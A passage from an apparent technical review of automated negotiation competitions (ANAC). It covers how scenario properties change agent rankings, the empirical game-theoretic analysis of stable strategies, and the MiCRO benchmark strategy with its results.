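| Above 0.325 | 0.471 | 68% | 0.690 |

As opposition rose, agents reached fewer agreements and earned less from those they reached. If they had still agreed 93% of the time in the third group, their average would have been about 0.64, so each effect accounts for about half of the fall.

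The ranking changed as well. DreamTeam109Agent came seventh when opposition was low and first when it was high. Renting does not explain this, but the agent's design may. It accepts any offer when it expects no further rounds, and it becomes less demanding towards opponents from whom it has earned little before. Over the whole tournament, it reached agreement in 94.5% of its negotiations, compared with 89% for ChargingBoul and 81% for LuckyAgent2022. Its readiness to settle is more valuable when other agents often fail to agree. When opposition is low, almost all agents reach agreement, so being ready to settle mainly means accepting worse deals.

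Renting then grouped the negotiations by distribution. Average utility rose from 0.516 in the group with the lowest distribution to 0.777 in the group with the highest, and the agreement rate rose from 72% to 91%, even though fewer offers are close to efficient when distribution is high. Renting's explanation is that when outcomes are widely scattered, some are likely to be very good for both parties.

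DreamTeam109Agent came second when the distribution was low and seventh when it was high. This may not be separate from the effect of opposition. Scenarios with a low distribution had low utilities and few agreements, like those with high opposition, so grouping by either measure probably separates many of the same scenarios. Renting did not vary one measure while holding the other constant.

Some differences between scenarios barely affect the ranking. Renting also grouped the scenarios by how good a deal two copies of MiCRO would reach, and a few agents moved by only one or two places.

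### The runner-up that came last

The 2014 competition produced an even larger change in rank. In Aydoğan, Jonker and colleagues, *A Baseline for Non-Linear Bilateral Negotiations*, the organisers describe the official final and a second experiment with five of the ten finalists:

| Agent | Official final | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Agent M | 0.755 (1st of 10) | 0.511 (2nd of 5) |
| DoNA | 0.742 (2nd) | 0.353 (5th) |
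| Gangster | 0.741 (3rd) | 0.543 (1st) |
| WhaleAgent | 0.711 (4th) | 0.490 (3rd) |
| E2Agent | 0.704 (6th) | 0.478 (4th) |

Both used non-additive preferences, so the value of one issue could depend on another. Each utility function was a set of constraints, such as a range of values for two issues together, and an outcome's utility was the sum of the values of all the constraints it satisfied. Agents could learn about the function only by asking for the utility of one outcome at a time, in scenarios with up to $10^{50}$ outcomes.

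In the second experiment, DoNA faced four opponents instead of the nine in the final, and the organisers replaced the 12 official scenarios with 108 new ones. Aydoğan and colleagues consider both changes important, but their results do not separate the effects of the two. Running the five agents against one another on the original scenarios would separate them.

DoNA's design suggests why the scenarios mattered. It chooses its behaviour based on only two features of a scenario, the discount factor and the reservation value. The 12 official scenarios combined three sizes with two discount factors and two reservation values, so DoNA took account of two of the three things that varied. For the new scenarios, the organisers varied the number of issues, the number of constraints, and how many issues each constraint involved, none of which affects DoNA's choice of behaviour.

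DoNA scored worst when the utility function had a single constraint, with 0.188 compared with at least 0.459 for each of the others. With 50 issues it scored 0.261, down from 0.431 with 10. But the organisers divided the results into groups and DoNA came last in every one, so no one type of new scenario was responsible for its fall.

The other four agents kept the same order, except that Agent M and Gangster changed places. Gangster had the highest average utility for every number of issues and every number of constraints. Agent M beat it only when all the constraints in a utility function involved the same number of issues, by 0.570 to 0.565.

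## Which strategies survive when entrants may switch?

The rankings so far assume the entrants are fixed. But people who have seen the results may choose differently next time, and they have little reason to pick the agent that came last. *Renting* therefore objects that tournament averages count every opponent equally, even though people will probably stop using the weak ones. An alternative is to let entrants switch strategies whenever that would earn them more, and see which strategies remain.

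Empirical game-theoretic analysis examines which strategies survive when entrants may switch. Ordinary game theory starts from a complete description of the game, which nobody can write down for negotiating agents because there is no limit to the strategies a programmer could invent. The empirical version starts from a fixed list of strategies, runs them against one another, and uses the measured payoffs to define the game. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) traces the method to the early 2000s, when researchers used it to study bidding in markets too complex to solve on paper.

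### From payoffs to equilibria

The analysis tests whether each agent in a tournament would score higher by switching to another strategy from the list while all the others kept theirs. In the 2011 final, for example, ValueModelAgent came last with a score of 0.617. If its team had entered a second copy of Gahboninho instead, that copy would have averaged 0.743 against the other seven agents.

Every finalist except Gahboninho would have gained by switching to Gahboninho. The team behind the winner, HardHeaded, would have earned 0.759 instead of 0.749. One reason is that that team's switch would have removed HardHeaded from the field, and Gahboninho earned less against HardHeaded than against any other opponent.

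Baarslag and colleagues applied this test to every possible tournament among the finalists. They counted a switch only if the gain was statistically significant, and where several agents could gain, they followed the switch with the largest gain. They then repeated the test on the new tournament. This can end in two ways:

- The switching stops at an equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone.
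- The switching goes round a fixed set of tournaments forever, which Baarslag and colleagues call a best reply cycle.

If there are several endings, the basin of attraction of each is the share of starting tournaments that lead to it. Williams explains that some starting tournaments must count for more than others because they are more likely to arise. If eight agents pick among three strategies at random, they can all pick the first in only one way, but they can split three, three and two in 560 ways.

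### Why 64 averages are enough

Eight agents that each choose one of eight strategies can do so in $8^8$ ways, or about 16.8 million. Only the number of agents using each strategy matters, which leaves 6,435 different tournaments. Baarslag and colleagues did not have to run them, because the payoff table is enough to work out the result for any mix of the finalists, as in the fourth section. If $n_c$ agents use strategy $c$, an agent using strategy $x$ scores

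$$\frac{\sum_c n_c\,U(x,c) - U(x,x)}{7}$$

The subtraction is there because an agent doesn't meet itself, although it does meet any other copies of its strategy. The formula uses only the 64 values of $U$, one for each of the eight strategies against every strategy, including itself. Of these, 56 were already available from the final, and self-play supplied the other eight.

This shortcut depends on the format. Baarslag and colleagues contrast it with a supply-chain competition in which six agents traded in the same market. Each agent's earnings there depended on all five others, so researchers had to simulate every combination.

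### Two players and a cycle without the winner

The simplest case has two players, who each pick one of the eight finalists to negotiate for them. Baarslag and colleagues found that none of the 36 possible pairs is an equilibrium, and that all of them lead to the same cycle.

Suppose the first player uses Gahboninho and the second uses the Nice Tit-for-Tat Agent. The first player earns 0.728 but could earn 0.793 with AgentK2, so it switches. The second player now earns 0.683 and switches to Gahboninho, which raises its score to 0.744. This leaves the first player with 0.633, so it switches to the Nice Tit-for-Tat Agent, the best reply to Gahboninho, and earns 0.716. The players have now exchanged their original strategies, and the cycle repeats with their roles reversed.

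HardHeaded is not in the cycle. It is the best reply only to IAMhaggler2011, which is the best reply only to BRAMAgent and ValueModelAgent. Neither of those two is the best reply to any strategy. Once players stop using BRAMAgent and ValueModelAgent, they have no reason to use IAMhaggler2011, and once they drop IAMhaggler2011, they have no reason to use HardHeaded.

This game is more settled than the cycle suggests, because two copies of Gahboninho are almost an equilibrium. Wellman and colleagues define the regret of a combination of strategies as the most that any player could gain by switching alone, so an exact equilibrium has a regret of zero. The Gahboninho pair has a regret of only 0.003, which is what a player would gain by switching to the Nice Tit-for-Tat Agent. The three pairs in the cycle have much higher regrets of 0.065, 0.061 and 0.083.

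Baarslag and colleagues also considered only pure equilibria, in which each player always uses one strategy, because they reasoned that people would want a predictable agent to represent them. The payoff table has a mixed equilibrium, in which players choose strategies at random with fixed probabilities. Both players use Gahboninho about 97% of the time and the Nice Tit-for-Tat Agent about 3%.

### Tournaments of eight

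Baarslag and colleagues then let eight agents choose among the strategies of the top three finalists, HardHeaded, Gahboninho and IAMhaggler2011. Switching leads from 92% of starting tournaments to an equilibrium in which all eight agents use Gahboninho. Each agent scores 0.713 there, and would score 0.706 if it alone switched to HardHeaded. The other 8% lead to a second equilibrium, in which six agents use HardHeaded and two use IAMhaggler2011.

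With all eight strategies available, eight copies of Gahboninho are no longer an equilibrium, because one agent can switch to the Nice Tit-for-Tat Agent and score 0.716. No agent would then gain by switching again. The agent that switched would score less if it switched back, and each of the seven remaining copies of Gahboninho scores 0.715 but would score 0.714 as HardHeaded or 0.704 as a second Nice Tit-for-Tat Agent. The Nice Tit-for-Tat Agent, which came seventh in the real final, would narrowly win this tournament.

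Only 37% of starting tournaments lead to that equilibrium. The other 63% lead to a cycle in which HardHeaded has the highest score in every tournament. A likely reason the switching never stops is that, in the payoff table, TheNegotiator does best against HardHeaded, Gahboninho does best against TheNegotiator, and the Nice Tit-for-Tat Agent does best against Gahboninho. Agents can then gain by switching back to HardHeaded. For example, in a tournament with three copies of Gahboninho, three of HardHeaded and two of the Nice Tit-for-Tat Agent, an agent that switches from Gahboninho to HardHeaded raises its average from 0.658 to 0.667.

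Baarslag and colleagues conclude that Gahboninho is a robust strategy, since it appears in most of the stable tournaments. That is a different achievement from winning, because HardHeaded outscores it throughout the cycle. These results also use payoffs averaged over all eight scenarios, and two of the individual scenarios gave quite different endings:

| Payoffs used | Players and strategies | Where the switching ends | Share of starting tournaments |
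|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all scenarios | 2 players, 8 strategies | Cycle of Gahboninho, AgentK2 and Nice Tit-for-Tat | 100% |
| Average of all scenarios | 8 players, top 3 strategies | 8 Gahboninho | 92% |
| | | 6 HardHeaded, 2 IAMhaggler2011 | 8% |
| Average of all scenarios | 8 players, 8 strategies | 7 Gahboninho, 1 Nice Tit-for-Tat | 37% |
| | | Cycle in which HardHeaded scores highest | 63% |
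| Energy only | 8 players, 8 strategies | 7 Gahboninho, 1 HardHeaded | 100% |
| Grocery only | 8 players, 8 strategies | 8 IAMhaggler2011 | 54% |
| | | Cycle of tougher strategies | 46% |

### Hawks and doves in Energy

In Energy, the electricity scenario, two copies of HardHeaded never agree because neither concedes enough. The same happens when HardHeaded meets ValueModelAgent, or when ValueModelAgent meets itself.

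In Baarslag and colleagues' comparison with the Hawk–Dove game, HardHeaded is the hawk and Gahboninho is the dove. The best reply to each strategy is the other, so neither is dominant. With two players, there are therefore two equilibria, each with one hawk and one dove.

In a tournament, the payoffs determine how many hawks there is room for. Suppose a dove earns $a$ from another dove and $b$ from a hawk, while a hawk earns $c$ from a dove and nothing from another hawk. If there are already $k$ hawks among the eight agents, a dove gains by becoming a hawk when

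$$(7-k)(c-a) > k\,b$$

The left side is the extra amount a dove that switched to hawk would take from the other doves, and the right side is what it would lose against the existing hawks. In Energy, the first hawk gains but a second would not. HardHeaded's extra earnings from each Gahboninho must therefore be at most a sixth of what Gahboninho gets from HardHeaded.

Many more hawks can survive in Nice or Die. With hardliners as the hawks and adaptive agents as the doves, the payoff table in the second section gives $a = 0.58$, $b = 0.16$ and $c = 1$. Agents then keep switching until there are six hardliners and two adaptive agents. In this stable equilibrium, the hardliners average 0.29 and the adaptive agents 0.22. All eight would do better if they were all adaptive, earning 0.58 each, but any one of them would then gain by becoming a hardliner.

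In Energy too, the single HardHeaded agent wins the tournament. The seven agents that use Gahboninho score lower, but none of them can improve its score by switching to HardHeaded, because it would then have to negotiate with the original HardHeaded agent.

### Grocery and the scenarios of 2012

In Grocery, which had the highest distribution of the 2011 scenarios, a good agreement could give the two sides an average of 0.867, but they had to search for it. If everyone uses IAMhaggler2011, nobody gains by switching, and slightly more than half of the starting tournaments lead to that outcome. Baarslag and colleagues explain that IAMhaggler2011, BRAMAgent and the Nice Tit-for-Tat Agent explore more of the possible deals and so find ones that are good for both sides. The remaining strategies, which lead to the cycle, try harder to exploit their opponents and may rarely reach those deals.

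In the actual final, ValueModelAgent came first in the Grocery scenario and IAMhaggler2011 came only fourth. The strategy that wins a scenario is evidently not necessarily the one entrants would settle on there if they could switch.

Williams found a similar dependence on the scenario among the 2012 agents. For each group of scenarios, he took the three agents with the highest averages and let eight entrants choose among them:

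| Scenarios | Where the switching ends |
|---|---|
| All 216 versions | 8 AgentLG |
| Heavy discounting ($d = 0.5$) | 8 IAMhaggler2012, or 8 CUHKAgent |
| Mild discounting ($d = 0.75$) | 8 AgentLG |
| No discounting | 4 TheNegotiator Reloaded, 4 AgentLG |
| Weak opposition | 4 TheNegotiator Reloaded, 3 AgentLG, 1 CUHKAgent |
| Strong opposition | 6 IAMhaggler2012 and 2 AgentLG, or 5 AgentLG and 3 OMACagent |

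Over all scenarios, AgentLG had the highest average and was the only strategy left after the switching, so the two methods agreed. In three of the five groups, however, no equilibrium had all the entrants using the same strategy. The group results are less certain than the overall result because they rest on fewer negotiations and because Williams had to include switches whose gains were not statistically significant.

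### The tenth-placed agent of 2022

Renting applied the method to the nineteen agents of the 2022 league. He reran the tournament with self-play included, averaging 2,500 negotiations for each entry in the payoff table. He then treated the table as a game in which two players each choose an agent.

ChargingBoul, which had the highest average in the rerun, is not the best reply to itself. Two copies earn 0.809 each, but a player who switches to MiCRO earns 0.822. The other player, still using ChargingBoul, then earns 0.764 and can raise that to 0.820 by switching too. Once both use MiCRO, neither can do better by switching alone.

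Both players using MiCRO is one of two pure equilibria. In the other, both use SuperAgent and earn 0.767. Against MiCRO, the best reply after MiCRO itself is ChargingBoul, which earns 0.056 less. Against SuperAgent, the best reply after SuperAgent itself is DreamTeam109Agent, which earns 0.023 less. Renting tested both equilibria against all eighteen alternatives and found them statistically significant.

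SuperAgent came fourth on average score, but MiCRO came only tenth, with 0.640. Renting explains that MiCRO does well against competitive opponents but fails to exploit weaker ones or reach agreement with them. For example, it earned 0.104 against ProcrastinAgent and 0.206 against SmartAgent. Those results lower MiCRO's tournament average, but they have no effect on an equilibrium in which nobody uses ProcrastinAgent or SmartAgent.

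Renting also found 21 mixed equilibria, all of which pay less than the two pure ones. The best of them uses only SuperAgent and MiCRO. Against SuperAgent, SuperAgent earns 0.767 and MiCRO 0.657. Against MiCRO, they earn 0.607 and 0.820. If an opponent chooses SuperAgent with probability $p$, the two are equally good when

$$0.767p + 0.607(1-p) = 0.657p + 0.820(1-p)$$

This gives $p = 0.66$ and a payoff of about 0.712 for each player. Because this value of $p$ is also the tipping point, someone choosing between these two agents should pick SuperAgent if more than 66% of the others will use it, and MiCRO otherwise. Renting favors the MiCRO equilibrium because it gives both players a higher payoff, but if nearly everyone already used SuperAgent, a person who switched to MiCRO alone would get a lower payoff.

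*MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa, 2025) reports a similar result for negotiations among three agents. It compares a version of MiCRO with the winners of ANAC 2015, 2017 and 2018 in all twenty possible groups of three, and finds two pure equilibria. In one, all three agents use MiCRO and earn 0.837 each. In the other, all three use PonPoko, the 2017 winner, and earn 0.746 each. The second equilibrium is fragile, because an agent that switched from PonPoko to MiCRO would lose only 0.0025.

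MiCRO was not dominant in the results of Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues, although they describe it as "strategically dominant or at least highly competitive". It was the best choice against four of the ten possible pairs of opponents, and the worst of the four strategies against a pair of one MiCRO and one PonPoko.

### What the method assumes

The analysis no longer assumes that every opponent is equally likely, which helps when weak entries have inflated the winner's average. But it does assume that people know the whole payoff table and always choose the strategy with the highest payoff for them. Renting considers this assumption disputable too, and sees advantages and disadvantages in both methods. In a market with many careless users, an agent might do better by exploiting the weak strategies that the equilibrium leaves out.

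Calculating the basins of attraction requires the further assumptions that agents start at random and then switch one at a time, always making the move with the largest gain. Real entrants might switch together or settle for the first improvement they find, so the 2011 figures of 37% and 63% are not forecasts of what people would do.

There may also be several equilibria, and the method does not determine which one people will reach or rank the strategies that drop out. If an equilibrium needs one hawk and seven doves, the method does not determine which agent is the hawk, although the hawk earns the most.

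Measurement error matters most when the gains from switching are small. If every measured payoff is within 0.001 of its true value, the measured gain from a switch can still be wrong by 0.002. Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, prove that with enough data, the equilibria of the true game are very likely to be at least approximate equilibria of the measured one, and that approximate equilibria of the measured game are also approximate equilibria of the true one. For the 2011 evidence, it is therefore safer to say that a field made up almost entirely of Gahboninho is close to stable than to say that the equilibrium has exactly seven copies. The equilibrium with two copies of MiCRO has a much larger margin.

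More data cannot make up for strategies that are missing from the list. In 2011, adding five strategies to the top three cut the largest basin for a pure equilibrium from 92% to 37%. Replacing just one strategy also made a large difference in Williams's analysis with heavy discounting, which he ran twice because two agents had tied for third place. The share of starting tournaments that led to eight copies of IAMhaggler2012 was 92% with AgentLG as the third strategy but only 53% with TheNegotiator Reloaded, although neither of these two agents was part of any equilibrium.

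## Is MiCRO, a very simple strategy, an exception?

MiCRO, one of the simplest strategies, is the best candidate for a generally good one. Among the agents of the 2022 league, two copies of MiCRO formed the better of the two pure equilibria, although MiCRO came only tenth on average score. Dave de Jonge introduced the strategy that year. In *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains Using the MiCRO Benchmark Strategy* (2022), he reports that it outperforms the leading agents of four earlier competitions, and concludes that the scenarios in those competitions were too easy.

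### How MiCRO makes and accepts offers

MiCRO stands for Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers. Before the negotiation starts, the agent lists every possible outcome from best to worst for itself. On each turn it compares $m$, the number of different offers it has made so far, with $n$, the number of different offers it has received:

- If $m \le n$, it proposes the next outcome on its list.
- If $m > n$, it repeats one of its earlier offers, chosen at random.

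MiCRO accepts an offer if it is worth at least as much to MiCRO as the least valuable offer MiCRO is currently willing to make. It never proposes or accepts anything below its reservation value.

These rules contain no opponent model, no clock and no parameters to tune. The agent does not need to know its utilities, as long as it can rank the outcomes. It resembles a tit-for-tat agent, but it ignores the size of the opponent's concessions. De Jonge argues that an agent cannot tell how much its opponent has given up without knowing the opponent's utilities. MiCRO therefore counts every new offer as a concession, even one that is worse for MiCRO than the previous offer.

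Suppose agents A and B both use MiCRO, and there are five possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Utility to A | Utility to B | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 0.95 | 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.095 |
| c | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.27 |
| d | 0.85 | 0.6 | 1.45 | 0.51 |
| e | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A starts at the top of the table and works down, while B starts at the bottom and works up:

| Turn | Offer | What the other agent would propose next | Reply |
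|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A offers a, worth 0 to B | e, worth 1 to B | B refuses |
| 2 | B offers e, worth 0 to A | b, worth 0.95 to A | A refuses |
| 3 | A offers b, worth 0.1 to B | d, worth 0.6 to B | B refuses |
| 4 | B offers d, worth 0.85 to A | c, worth 0.9 to A | A refuses |
| 5 | A offers c, worth 0.3 to B | c, worth 0.3 to B | B accepts |

They agree on c, although d has the higher sum and product. On turn 4, A refuses d to gain 0.05, and B loses 0.3 as a result. If B makes the first offer, they still agree on c.

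### Balanced scenarios

The agents missed d because MiCRO measures concessions by the number of steps, not by the utility lost. A loses only 0.05 with each step, while B loses 0.4 with its first and 0.3 with its second. Without outcomes b and c, the agents would agree on d. Adding two outcomes that A likes almost as much as its favourite therefore moves the agreement in A's favour.

A scenario is balanced if two MiCRO agents reach an optimal agreement in it. De Jonge defines the optimum as the Nash bargaining solution, while Renting defines it as the outcome with the highest sum of utilities. The five-outcome scenario is unbalanced by both definitions, since d is the optimum under each.

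An outcome's rank for a party is the number of outcomes that party likes at least as much, including the outcome itself. De Jonge proves that if a Pareto-efficient outcome has the same rank for both parties, its utilities are exactly the lowest that two MiCRO agents need to accept. A scenario is therefore balanced if its optimal outcome has the same rank for both parties. Outcome c has rank three for both A and B, while d has rank four for A and two for B.

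Many of ANAC's scenarios come close to this. In 29 of the 35 scenarios from 2012 and 2013, de Jonge found that the lowest utilities MiCRO agents need to accept were within 0.1 of the Nash solution for both parties. In 20 of them, they were within 0.05. He saw no obvious reason for this symmetry, but the designers may have built both parties' utility functions in the same way, so that neither party had many more attractive outcomes than the other.

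The random scenarios of 2022 were somewhat less balanced than the scenarios from 2012 and 2013. Renting measured how far the sum of utilities in a deal between two MiCRO agents falls short of the highest possible sum. The shortfall was at most 0.05 in 62% of the 2022 scenarios, compared with 80% of the earlier ones. But it was exactly zero in about a third of the 2022 scenarios, and Renting does not explain why random scenarios should be so balanced.

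### Why MiCRO is a best response to itself

In 2024, de Jonge proved that MiCRO is a best response to itself among what he calls consistent strategies, under conditions that Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues describe as typical of ANAC.

De Jonge explains consistency with a sale. A seller asks for $100, the buyer offers $75, and the seller then lowers the price to $50. This is inconsistent, because the seller should at least have tried proposing $75 first. A consistent agent follows three rules:

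- It does not propose an outcome after refusing one that was at least as good for it, unless it has since proposed the refused outcome itself.
- It does not accept an outcome after refusing a better one, with the same exception.
- It does not refuse an offer that is at least as good for it as something it has already proposed.

Some designers build such rules into their agents. If *ChargingBoul*'s agent is about to propose something worse for itself than an offer it has refused, it proposes the best refused offer instead.

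The central step of the proof is that a consistent opponent cannot make MiCRO concede past a certain point on its list. The reasoning is simplest if neither party is indifferent between any two outcomes, delay does not make any outcome worse, and there is enough time for all the offers. Suppose A uses MiCRO, and the two parties' top $k$ outcomes have exactly one in common, $w$, while their top $k-1$ have none. In the example, $k$ is 3 and $w$ is c.

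A goes below the top $k$ outcomes on its list only after it has offered all of them, including $w$, and has received $k$ different offers from B. If B offered $w$, the two would already have agreed on it, because neither can consistently refuse an outcome it has proposed. If B didn't offer $w$, at least one of its $k$ offers was worse for B than $w$, because at most $k-1$ outcomes are better for B. B has then both refused $w$ and proposed something worse for itself, which is inconsistent in either order. A consistent B therefore either reaches a deal while A is still within its top $k$ or reaches no deal.

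B cannot do better than $w$ within A's top $k$. Any outcome there that B preferred to $w$ would also be in B's top $k$, and the two lists would then share a second outcome. B gets $w$ by using MiCRO, so no other consistent strategy gives B a better outcome.

This version of the argument also applies to the five-outcome example, even though that scenario is unbalanced. Neither agent can gain by abandoning MiCRO, but the deal they reach, c, is a poor one. In a balanced scenario, neither agent can gain by switching either, and the deal they reach is good.

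The restriction to consistent strategies matters because MiCRO counts any new offer as a concession, even a useless one. If there were a sixth outcome, f, worth 0.05 to each agent, B could refuse A's offer of c on turn 5 and propose f. A would refuse f, count it as a third new offer, and propose d. B could then accept d and get 0.6 instead of 0.3. The trick is risky when B does not know A's preferences, because if B proposed a instead of f, A would accept it and B would get nothing. De Jonge argues only that most agents are consistent most of the time.

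### Results against leading agents

De Jonge tested MiCRO in four small tournaments against the top agents of earlier competitions. The averages here exclude self-play:

| Opponents | Scenarios | MiCRO | Best of the others | Two copies of MiCRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top four of 2012 | 9 | 0.663 | AgentLG, 0.66 | 0.790 |
| Top three of 2013 | 18 | 0.66 | MetaAgent, 0.64 | 0.745 |
| Top three of 2018 | 18 | 0.641 | Beta One, 0.636 | 0.745 |
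| Top three of 2019 | 12 | 0.75 | AgentGG, 0.75 | 0.753 |

MiCRO came first in two of the four tournaments, 2013 and 2018, and shared first place in the other two. Its leads were small, but it used only a ranking of the outcomes, while many of its opponents used elaborate models. Counting self-play widens its lead in three of the four tournaments. In the 2012 group, for example, MiCRO then scores 0.689 and AgentLG scores 0.66.

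MiCRO against itself was an equilibrium in all four groups, and in three of them it was the only equilibrium de Jonge found. The 2018 group had a second pure equilibrium, Beta One against itself, in which each agent scored 0.708, compared with 0.745 when both used MiCRO.

The results with the 2018 and 2019 agents are less conclusive because their designers had prepared for different tasks. In the 2018 competition, each negotiation had three parties, and the 2019 agents had to work with incomplete information about their own preferences. De Jonge acknowledges this, and added the 2012 and 2013 agents because they came from ordinary two-party competitions.

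MiCRO was not always the best choice, even among these agents. In the 2012 group, it earned the most against AgentLG and against itself, but CUHKAgent earned more against OMACagent (0.66 to MiCRO's 0.629) and TheNegotiator Reloaded (0.77 to 0.745). In the 2013 group, MiCRO earned at least as much as any alternative against all four strategies, including itself. It was therefore dominant in that group as far as the measurements can show, although two of the four comparisons were within 0.01.

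All four tournaments also left out the lower-ranked agents, which probably helped MiCRO. De Jonge (2022) wrote in *MiCRO Agent 2022*, the short report he submitted with his entry to the 2022 league, that MiCRO is hard to exploit but cannot exploit weaker opponents, so it might not score very high in a tournament that included them. Its tenth place was consistent with that warning.

MiCRO did much better in the 2023 league, coming second of 15, as Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues report. The challenge that year was to learn from previous opponents, and agents could store data between negotiations (ANAC, 2023). This might seem to favour other agents, since the original MiCRO stores nothing. Its rise from tenth to second under broadly similar rules suggests that the other entrants mattered a great deal, but nobody has run both sets of entrants under identical conditions to separate their effect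 from that of other changes.

### Three parties

With more than one opponent, MiCRO needs a new rule for when to concede. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues considered having it match the highest, average, or lowest number of new offers made by its opponents. They rejected the first two because two MiCRO agents could keep conceding to each other while a third agent conceded nothing. Under the rule they chose, MiCRO makes a new offer only if every opponent has made at least as many as it has.

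This rule can cause a deadlock in a three-party negotiation, where all three agents must accept a deal. Suppose the first agent repeats an old offer while it waits for the second to concede. The second agent prefers that offer to its own next one, so it accepts instead of making a new offer. The third agent rejects the offer and also waits. Nobody has made a new offer, so the same sequence can repeat until the deadline. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues solved this by also counting acceptance of a new offer as a concession.

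They tested the new version on ten scenarios from ANAC 2015, against three past winners. Every combination of three agents took part, including several copies of the same agent, and the agents swapped roles. Utilities are on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Agent | Average utility | Average when it reached agreement | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiCRO | 81.40 | 87.53 | 92.6% |
| AgreeableAgent2018 | 80.46 | 81.70 | 98.3% |
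| PonPoko | 79.59 | 88.07 | 89.6% |
| Atlas3 | 75.84 | 76.51 | 99.0% |

MiCRO came first by getting better deals than AgreeableAgent2018 and reaching agreement more often than PonPoko. Its lead of 0.94 may not be statistically significant, since the standard errors of the top two scores are 0.35 and 0.32.

MiCRO was the best response to four of the ten possible pairs of opponents. In three of the ten comparisons, the difference was 0.25 points or less, so the true number could be anywhere from three to six. MiCRO fell furthest behind the best response against two copies of Atlas3, which almost always reaches agreement. MiCRO earned 91.28 against them, and AgreeableAgent2018 earned 99.45. The next largest gap was against a much tougher pair, one MiCRO and one PonPoko, where MiCRO earned 63.13 and AgreeableAgent2018 earned 70.05. Against two copies of AgreeableAgent2018, MiCRO earned 86.05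 and PonPoko earned 91.81.

### Why this is not dominance

De Jonge's theorem is only about how to play against MiCRO itself. A dominant strategy would have to be the best choice against every opponent, and in Nice or Die MiCRO is not. Against a hardliner, MiCRO proposes its favourite outcome, then the even split, and repeats those two until the deadline. It earns 0, while an agent that concedes on its last turn earns 0.16. Against the linear conceder, MiCRO agrees to the even split and earns 0.3, while an agent that waits earns 1.

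Renting's payoff table for the 2022 league contains examples of both weaknesses:

| Opponent | MiCRO earned | ChargingBoul earned | Highest earner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcrastinAgent | 0.104 | 0.490 | SuperAgent, 0.547 |
| SmartAgent | 0.206 | 0.427 | RGAgent, 0.465 |
| BIUagent | 0.336 | 0.622 | CompromisingAgent, 0.694 |
| AgentFish | 0.875 | 0.943 | ProcrastinAgent, 1.000 |
| Agent007 | 0.916 | 0.881 | ProcrastinAgent, 0.995 |

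MiCRO lost far more by failing to agree than by failing to exploit generous opponents. It reached agreement in 71% of its negotiations and averaged 0.640. Since a failed negotiation scored zero, its deals were worth about 0.90 on average. ChargingBoul's deals were worth only about 0.83, but it reached agreement 89% of the time and averaged 0.739. MiCRO was the best choice against only two of the nineteen agents, ChargingBoul and itself, and its lead against ChargingBoul was small enough to be due to chance.

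The two agents' rules suggest why they did so differently against ProcrastinAgent. If an opponent repeats its early offers for most of the negotiation, MiCRO stops conceding too. When the opponent finally starts making new offers, MiCRO moves only one place down its list for each, and the list could contain thousands of outcomes. ChargingBoul uses its previous meeting with an opponent to estimate when that opponent will start making new offers. If it expects a late start, it delays its own concessions to match, but near the deadline it lowers the minimum utility it demands from 0.5 to 0.3, giving up some utility for a better chance of a deal.

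MiCRO can also concede too slowly when the opponent cooperates. In de Jonge's experiments the agents had three minutes, and two copies of MiCRO always agreed within 80 seconds, even in the Energy scenario with its 390,625 outcomes. Brue and colleagues allowed only about 500 rounds in most of their simulated markets, in scenarios of up to 10,000 outcomes, so in the larger ones MiCRO could propose only a small fraction of the outcomes. In the market with equal shares of four strategies, its score was statistically indistinguishable from the conceders' score. Brue and colleagues point out that MiCRO's effectiveness could depend heavily on the time available.

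They also raised one party's utility for every outcome except its favourite. Boulware agents and conceders scored higher as a result, because they often settle for such outcomes. MiCRO's scores did not change significantly. Because it concedes by the smallest possible step each time, it may never reach the deals that have become more attractive.

### A test of the scenarios

De Jonge designed MiCRO as a benchmark for other strategies and does not recommend it for practical use or for negotiating with people. If an agent with an elaborate opponent model cannot beat MiCRO, which has none, the agent's results in the scenarios tested are poor evidence that its model helps.

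De Jonge therefore recommends that researchers test new strategies on harder problems, such as the very large, non-additive scenarios of ANAC 2014 or the board game Diplomacy. He adds that anyone who still uses the traditional scenarios should at least include MiCRO among the opponents. He considers opponent modelling essential to negotiation, but objects to drawing conclusions about it from these scenarios alone. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues extend the criticism to the three-party scenarios of 2015, where MiCRO again did well without modelling its opponents.

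Renting's results complicate the explanation that MiCRO does well because scenarios are balanced. He expected MiCRO to do better in balanced scenarios, but found that all the agents did. Their average utility was 0.689 in scenarios where two MiCRO agents would reach the highest possible sum, and 0.611 in scenarios where two MiCRO agents would fall more than 0.05 short of it. Opposition and distribution affected the scores more. Balance may therefore make a scenario easier for every agent without favoring MiCRO, and in 2022 it did not make up for MiCRO's failure to reach agreements with some opponents.

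## Can an agent adapt to every opponent?

If no fixed strategy is best, a designer could build an agent that adapts its strategy to each case. Researchers have tried tuning a strategy for an expected set of opponents, choosing among several tuned strategies, learning from earlier meetings with the same opponent, and training a neural network by trial and error. The hard test for all of these approaches is an opponent the agent has not met before.

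### Tuning a strategy by computer

Designers usually set their agents' parameters by hand. In *Automated Configuration of Negotiation Strategies*, Renting, Hoos and Jonker gave this job to an optimisation program. Their agent has 13 adjustable parameters, of which four control what it accepts, three control what it demands, and six control how it searches for offers. On each turn it looks for the outcome $\omega$ with the highest value of

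$$F(t)\,u(\omega) + (1 - F(t))\,f(\omega), \qquad F(t) = \delta\,(1 - t^{1/e})$$

Here $u$ is the agent's own utility, and $f$ is one of five functions that score the outcome by its estimated value to the opponent. The parameter $\delta$ sets how much the agent's own utility counts at the start, and $e$ sets how fast the agent concedes, as in the time-dependent tactics.

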